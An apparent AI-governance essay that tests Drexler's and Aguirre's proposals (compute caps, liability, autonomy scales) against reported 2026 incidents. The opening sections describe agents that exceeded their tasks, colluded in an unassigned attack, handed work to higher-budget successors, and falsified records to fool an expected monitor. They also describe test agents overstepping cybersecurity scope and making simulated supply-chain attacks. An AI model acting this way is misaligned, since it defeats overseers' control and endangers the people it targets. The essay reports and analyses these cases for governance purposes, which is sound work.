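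The limits on each run did not contain the project either. One agent passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The group pursued a plan nobody had assigned, much as Drexler had feared, though its members were already agents and not simple services.

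METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active in the exchange for some hours before the attack quickly joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignments, so an agent can evidently understand the limits of its task and still ignore them. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to everyone, and because they tended to help their "peers".

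Whether this also counts against Drexler's argument about collusion depends on how many of his conditions the test met.

| Condition that should disrupt collusion | The July test |
|---|---|
| Many participants have to join | Many joined, but the attack did not need them all |
| One defector can ruin the plan | No; the others could carry on |
| Participants have different histories and objectives | Mostly no; one model did most of the work, and the agents wanted the same thing |
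| Each makes a single decision that the others mostly cannot see | No; many agents ran for days and read one another's messages |
| Participants know little about their common situation | No; they shared what they learned |

The entry on diversity draws on a summary with the same title by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. He wrote that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. METR adds that the agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models.

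Large numbers helped the agents in July, contrary to what Drexler's list might suggest, because each new member could do some of the work. A big group is an obstacle when a conspiracy needs everyone's silence. The LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, but the attack went ahead without it. The critics in Drexler's proposal would have had the job of objecting, but somebody would still have had to act on their objections.

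The agents' response to supervision is more troubling for him. They believed that a model would read their records to see how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief led some agents to look for ways to falsify the records. Investigators examined roughly 1,300 records and found false entries in about 7 percent. The falsifications the investigators noticed were small trials, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, agents may try to defeat any checker they can tamper with, so mutual checking only works if they can't tamper with the checks.

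The incident therefore does not refute Drexler's account of collusion, because most of his conditions were missing. It does count against his assumption that developers can control what each system receives. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate, but they undid the separation through shared software that apparently nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Developers may have to protect such conditions from the systems they apply to. A proof of isolation might have helped, since isolation is a property of software, but only if the proof's world model had included the shared program.

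This evidence has limits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that communicated were a small minority, and the 90 percent figure applies only to that minority. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and METR says such agents are often unreliable.

Later the same month, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, went beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. AISI examined 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, so these rates are only a rough guide to how the models differ.

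According to OpenAI, the instructions for this test named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. AISI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters to measure what the model could do. Its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm, and leaves it uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people.

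In September, AISI reported that, in an entirely simulated test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, but the result is some evidence against expecting more capable models to keep to their assignments without further measures.

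AISI's July rates are the kind of numbers Aguirre asks for, but they come with no reason to believe they hold in other settings. A model that oversteps in a simulated break-in may behave quite differently when it handles refunds. Testers could also use simulations to measure how much Drexler's conditions help, by running the same scenario with and without a different model checking each step and comparing how often the agent leaves its task.

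## What the proposed limits would do to a system of services

Drexler and Aguirre both recommend building systems from separate components that do separate jobs, with a different model checking each step. The campaigners' proposed laws would apply to such a system as well as to a single large model, and an invented example shows how.

Suppose a company builds a system for medical research from six AI models. A planner divides a question, such as how to slow a kidney disease, into smaller tasks and assigns them. A literature reader summarizes existing research, and a molecule designer proposes compounds that might work as drugs. Three critics then look for toxic effects, weak evidence and simpler treatments that the planner missed. Researchers choose the disease, read the results and decide what to test.

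This follows Drexler's 2019 account of AI design services fairly closely. One component talks with the client, and another turns the client's wishes into precise specifications. The core of the system then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. Drexler regarded human oversight as part of the job, because a designer has to find out what people want.

### Counting the computation behind an answer

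Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any output includes the training of every network that contributed. Suppose the company trained each of its six models separately, on data made by people, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP each. All six affect the final proposal, so the total is

6 × (2 × 10^26) = 1.2 × 10^27

and the system breaks the cap before it has done any work. Now suppose the company trains one base model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and adapts it six times, at 10^25 FLOP per adaptation. The total is

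5 × 10^26 + 6 × 10^25 = 5.6 × 10^26

which is little more than half the cap. These calculations apply Aguirre's definitions, but the examples are not his. His own examples in the appendix cover one network at a time, including fine-tuned and distilled ones.

The second total counts the base model once, which is the natural reading because Appendix A defines the computations behind an output as a set, and a set contains each item only once. A regulator who added up the training totals of the six adapted models would count the base model six times. Appendix B leads to a third answer because it applies the limit to training runs, and the tiers in Appendix D likewise apply it to each model.

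| Counting rule | Six separate models | One base model, adapted six times |
|---|---|---|
| Everything behind the output, each computation once | 1.2 × 10^27, over the cap | 5.6 × 10^26, under |
| Sum of the six models' training totals | 1.2 × 10^27, over | 3.06 × 10^27, over |
| Each model by itself | 2 × 10^26, under | 5.1 × 10^26, under |

The first rule is closest to Aguirre's main text, and it favors one general model over several independent ones. If the company trains six separate models, each can use at most about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A shared base model can use up to 9.4 × 10^26, more than five times as much. The rule therefore gives a company that wants the most capable components a reason to derive them all from one model, but Drexler's argument against collusion depends on critics that differ from one another. Each independent critic the company adds also leaves less computation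 for the other models.

Supporters of the cap can reply that most components don't need to be so large. The molecule designer could be a specialized program like AlphaFold, which would add almost nothing to the total. The services Drexler described in 2019 were mostly of this kind, and the cap would hardly affect a system made of them. But the cap would constrain a system with several large general models, and a critic probably needs broad knowledge to find a general planner's mistakes.

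Regulators could also adjust the cap, as Aguirre intends. But a cap high enough for six separate models would also allow a single model of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. It might be better to leave critics out of the count, though critics in a design system are often part of the search. If the designer proposes a million compounds and a critic picks the best one, much of the intelligence in the result came from the critic. A safe exemption would cover only critics that can veto proposals, not those that rank them or suggest improvements. It would also have to limit how often the designer could try again, because a designer with unlimited attempts could use even vetoes to guide its search.

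Companies could also comply by using the cutoff for human changes. If researchers substantially rewrote the conclusions of the planner and the literature reader before giving them to the other four models, the count for the final proposal would stop at the researchers' version and come to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is under the cap. This would reward companies for keeping people in the middle of the work, as Aguirre wants, but it would also tempt them to hire people to make token changes.

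The count is harder if the planner can choose services while it works. Drexler suggested that software could represent tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, with similar ones close together, and send each task to the nearest service. The company could not know the total in advance because it would not know which models would contribute to an answer. Aguirre's plan to attach a proof of computation to every output would help, since the planner could add up the figures as answers arrived.

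But the total for each model does not show how much training compute two models share. Two services might each have a reported total of 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If they share a base model of 5 × 10^26, their joint total is 5.2 × 10^26. If they share nothing, it is 1.02 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap. The proof would therefore have to identify each model's ancestors, which some companies would rather keep secret.

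### How much work fits under the speed limit

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would let a system process text at the speed of 10,000 to 100,000 people, but models that reason at length need far more computation. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test of abstract reasoning. Competent people solve such a puzzle in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so he concludes that matching their speed takes roughly 10^20 FLOP per second. The limit would thus let such a model work at about human speed, though given the width of his ranges, the true figure could be anywhere from a tenth of that speed to ten times it.

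If all six models in the medical system reasoned this heavily at once, they would need about six times the permitted speed. The company could run them more slowly or one after another with little loss, because laboratory experiments often take weeks. Eight hours at the maximum speed would still supply 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 290 to 2,900 of those puzzles. The limit would matter more in trading or combat, where a delay of seconds can be important.

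Together, the two caps would also limit how long a fast system could work unattended. Each day's results shape the next day's plan, so the computation behind the latest output keeps growing. The version with a shared base model starts with 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP already used, which leaves 4.4 × 10^26 for running it. That would last about 51 days at the maximum speed, or about 14 years at 10^18 FLOP per second, the speed at which Aguirre's reporting duty begins. If a person substantially changed the plan, the earlier work would no longer count toward the total, but the models' training still would. This resembles Drexler's idea of limiting a task's duration, although Aguirre does not present the cap that way.

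### Whether the whole system is general, capable and autonomous

Strict liability would apply to systems that combine autonomy, generality and capability. Aguirre expects a composite system, taken as a whole, to be general and capable. The company might argue that medical research is a narrow field, but a system that did most of the varied work Drexler described would hardly fit the safe harbor for narrow systems. Its legal treatment would therefore probably depend on its autonomy.

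At first, the planner shows each step to a researcher and waits for approval. Later, the company connects the planner to an automated laboratory that makes and tests the compounds. The planner now receives the results and chooses the next experiment itself. Nobody has retrained any of the six models, but a short piece of connecting software has turned the system into an agent.

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy already covers a system that somebody could easily convert in this way. He doesn't apply it to GPT-4, though a wrapper can make an agent of that too, and his remarks on reliability help to explain why. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of completing 20 steps is

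P(success) = r^20

This is about 12 percent when r is 90 percent, 54 percent when r is 97 percent, and 90 percent when r is 99.5 percent. A wrapper that made a clumsy agent out of GPT-4 could therefore make a competent one out of a more accurate model. A developer might lose the safe harbor for passive systems just by reducing the model's errors. Someone else could also publish a better wrapper after the regulator had approved the model, so the developer would need to renew its safety case regularly even if the model stayed the same.

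The company could instead try to show that the system is controllable. Suppose a short, separate program sends orders to the laboratory and rejects any order without a researcher's signature. Inspectors could examine that program much more easily than they could prove what the planner would do in a new setting, and engineers might be able to prove that no order can bypass it. This is a good use of a safety case, and it is possible because the system is divided into components, but the check would not help if the researcher signed every order without reading it.

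Under joint and several liability, it also matters who built the system. In a note, Aguirre limits the duty to those who create, provide or host models, and excludes end users. A hospital that only uses the medical system would be an end user, but one that connects a rented planner to its own laboratory has arguably created a new system.

The literature reader may qualify as passive by itself, but Aguirre does not specify whether a component keeps its safe harbor inside a larger system that has none. If the component loses it, the reader's supplier may have to pay for harm caused by a design it never saw. The supplier might then refuse to deal with small customers, or one large company might make every component itself. If the component keeps its safe harbor, an injured patient may be left with a claim against a small assembler that has no money, which joint liability should prevent.

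The precedents Aguirre cites include strict liability for transporting explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste. A gasoline supplier knows what it is selling, but the supplier of a literature-reading service may not know that a customer is using it to build an AGI. A legislature could address this by placing strict liability on whoever connects the components and requiring them to carry insurance.

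### Measuring autonomy and generality

A court or regulator would need a way to tell how autonomous the medical system is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. It proposes describing an agent by four properties: autonomy, generality, the complexity of its goals, and efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings). Its examples include ChatGPT 3.5 answering questions without tools and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools. Treating a model and its tools as one system makes sense for liability, because the planner's freedom depends heavily on what the company connects it to.

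*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, includes a scale on which a first-level system performs a single automated task, a second-level system performs a range of tasks, and a fifth-level system performs all tasks without oversight or control. The step from the first level to the second adds tasks but does not necessarily remove any supervision, so in Aguirre's terms it is an increase in generality. A regulator who used this scale to measure autonomy would count generality twice and could place a closely supervised system in too strict a tier.

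Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid this problem by classifying agents by the user's role, which moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. On their scale, researchers using the same planner could be approvers while they have to sign its orders and only observers after the company removes that requirement. They suggest using the levels in certificates that would govern how agents behave, alone or in groups.

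However, Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. If the critics approved the planner's orders, the medical system could have an approver at every step and no person involved. A legislature that adopted the scale to protect human control would have to require a human approver.

Inspectors could also read the software that connects the models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports a pilot in which researchers rated several applications by inspecting their code, using a classification based on AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents. This suits composite systems because the connecting code determines which tools the planner can reach and whether anyone must approve its choices. Inspectors can also read the code before anyone runs the system, which reduces the danger of testing a capable agent. But they cannot tell from the code everything a model will do with its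 permissions. They might also have missed the shared software through which OpenAI's agents communicated in July 2026.

Generality is harder to assess in a composite system because it can change without any change to the models. If the planner can call outside services, the system's range of tasks grows whenever somebody publishes a new service, so an assessment made at approval could be out of date within a month.

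Existing law does not set the missing threshold. The European Union's AI Act covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy, which it explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. That wording could cover the planner both before and after the company connects it to the laboratory. Aguirre objects that the Act regulates general-purpose AI without treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it exempts military systems. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to register models above 10^26 FLOP. The order would have covered every model in both versions of the example, but the government has since rescinded it.

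Medical law already controls part of the example system's work, since it generally requires the human oversight that Drexler relied on. A new drug would have to pass the same trials whether a chemist or an AI system designed it. These rules protect patients fairly well, but they don't specify how freely the planner may act before anyone proposes a trial.

### When the system improves itself

Suppose the planner detects that the literature reader keeps missing studies in Japanese, and it has another AI service develop a better reader. A ban on superintelligence would have to control this ability to develop new services, which Drexler equated with general intelligence. Aguirre describes AI's improvement of AI as a cycle with several stages, the later ones faster. The table gives his timescales for four of these stages and shows what each might look like in the medical system.

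| Stage | Timescale | In the medical system |
|---|---|---|
| AI generates training data | Months | The reader writes summaries that the company uses to train a new critic |
| AI builds its own tools | Days to weeks | The planner writes a program that connects the designer to a chemical database |
| Groups of AI systems improve how they work together | Hours to weeks | The six models change how they divide the work |
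| AI autonomously improves itself | Unknown | The system designs and trains its successors without people |

Taken literally, the rule in "A Narrow Path" against AI that improves AI would probably forbid all four. Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, which would restrict the first two less. The blogger starship006 (2024) called the conditions in "A Narrow Path" "fairly costly" when the plan appeared. If Anthropic's figures are right, a ban on AI assistance in AI development would be much more burdensome now.

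As of May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to internal company data reported in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024. In one test, Claude made code run 52 times as fast, compared with four times for skilled people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the same share of code, while a headline in The Decoder puts it above 90 percent.

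All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. They also measure code better than research. An eightfold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in progress, because engineers may now ask for programs that were never worth writing by hand.

An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, examined Anthropic's claims about models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR was skeptical of evidence from surveys, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research becomes fully automatic. A ban that took effect only at full automation could therefore miss much of the acceleration. A ban on all AI assistance would cover it, but would also stop most of the programming at a company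 like Anthropic.

Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to a summary in The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, which the company considers unlikely. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people still choose its direction, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems fully take over their own improvement. Campaigners for tool AI could accept something like the second future but would want to prevent the third. The share of code written by AI can't be used to tell these two futures apart, since it could be close to 100 percent in both.

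Drexler distinguished more usefully between participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate do some of the research and may slow it down. People who guide it set objectives and judge results, while people who monitor it watch for danger and intervene. He argued that developers could give up participation in basic research and keep the other two. Guidance corresponds fairly well to the human role in Anthropic's second future.

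Human review of code, a form of participation, has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, The Next Web reports. Advocates of human control could make this review mandatory for any change to the software that trains a new model. The delay would be deliberate, since they want people to keep up with the process. But reviewers can approve changes without understanding them. If a reviewer once had an hour for each change, and the same staff must now review eight times as many changes of the same size, she has seven and a half minutes for each. A rule requiring a reviewer's signature would therefore also have to address staffing or limit the rate of changes.

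#### What a cap on computation would add

Supporters of Aguirre's plan can also reply that a cap does not have to stop AI research. It limits the models that the research produces, whether people or AI systems designed them. This is a considerable advantage, because inspectors can count the computation in a training run more easily than they can decide how much of the work a person did.

Read literally, Appendix A would restrict automated research even more, because a change in the training software could change everything the resulting model produces. If an older model wrote that software, its own training therefore belongs in the count. Suppose three successive models take 3, 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and each writes the training software for the next. The total behind the third model's answers is

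(3 + 4 + 5) × 10^26 = 1.2 × 10^27

which breaks the cap, although no single training run comes close to it. The count would stop at an earlier model only where a person had significantly changed the software. A reviewer who approved the code without changing it would not be enough.

This would slow recursive improvement, though it is unclear whether Aguirre intended that. His examples mention training data, fine-tuning and distillation, but not software written by AI. He also says that for a network trained on data made by people, the total is the training computation that developers customarily report. The literal rule would be very hard to apply widely. If AI wrote part of the medical system's database software, the system's developer would have to trace that AI model's history too. Regulators would probably need to exclude ordinary software and keep the rule for code that designs or trains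 AI models.

Without that rule, automated research would weaken the cap faster. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress that Aguirre cites, the cap would have to fall tenfold in about 15 months, instead of two and a half years, to stay equally strict. If an international agency then took a year to agree on a lower cap, the delay would allow about as much extra capability as raising the cap sixfold.
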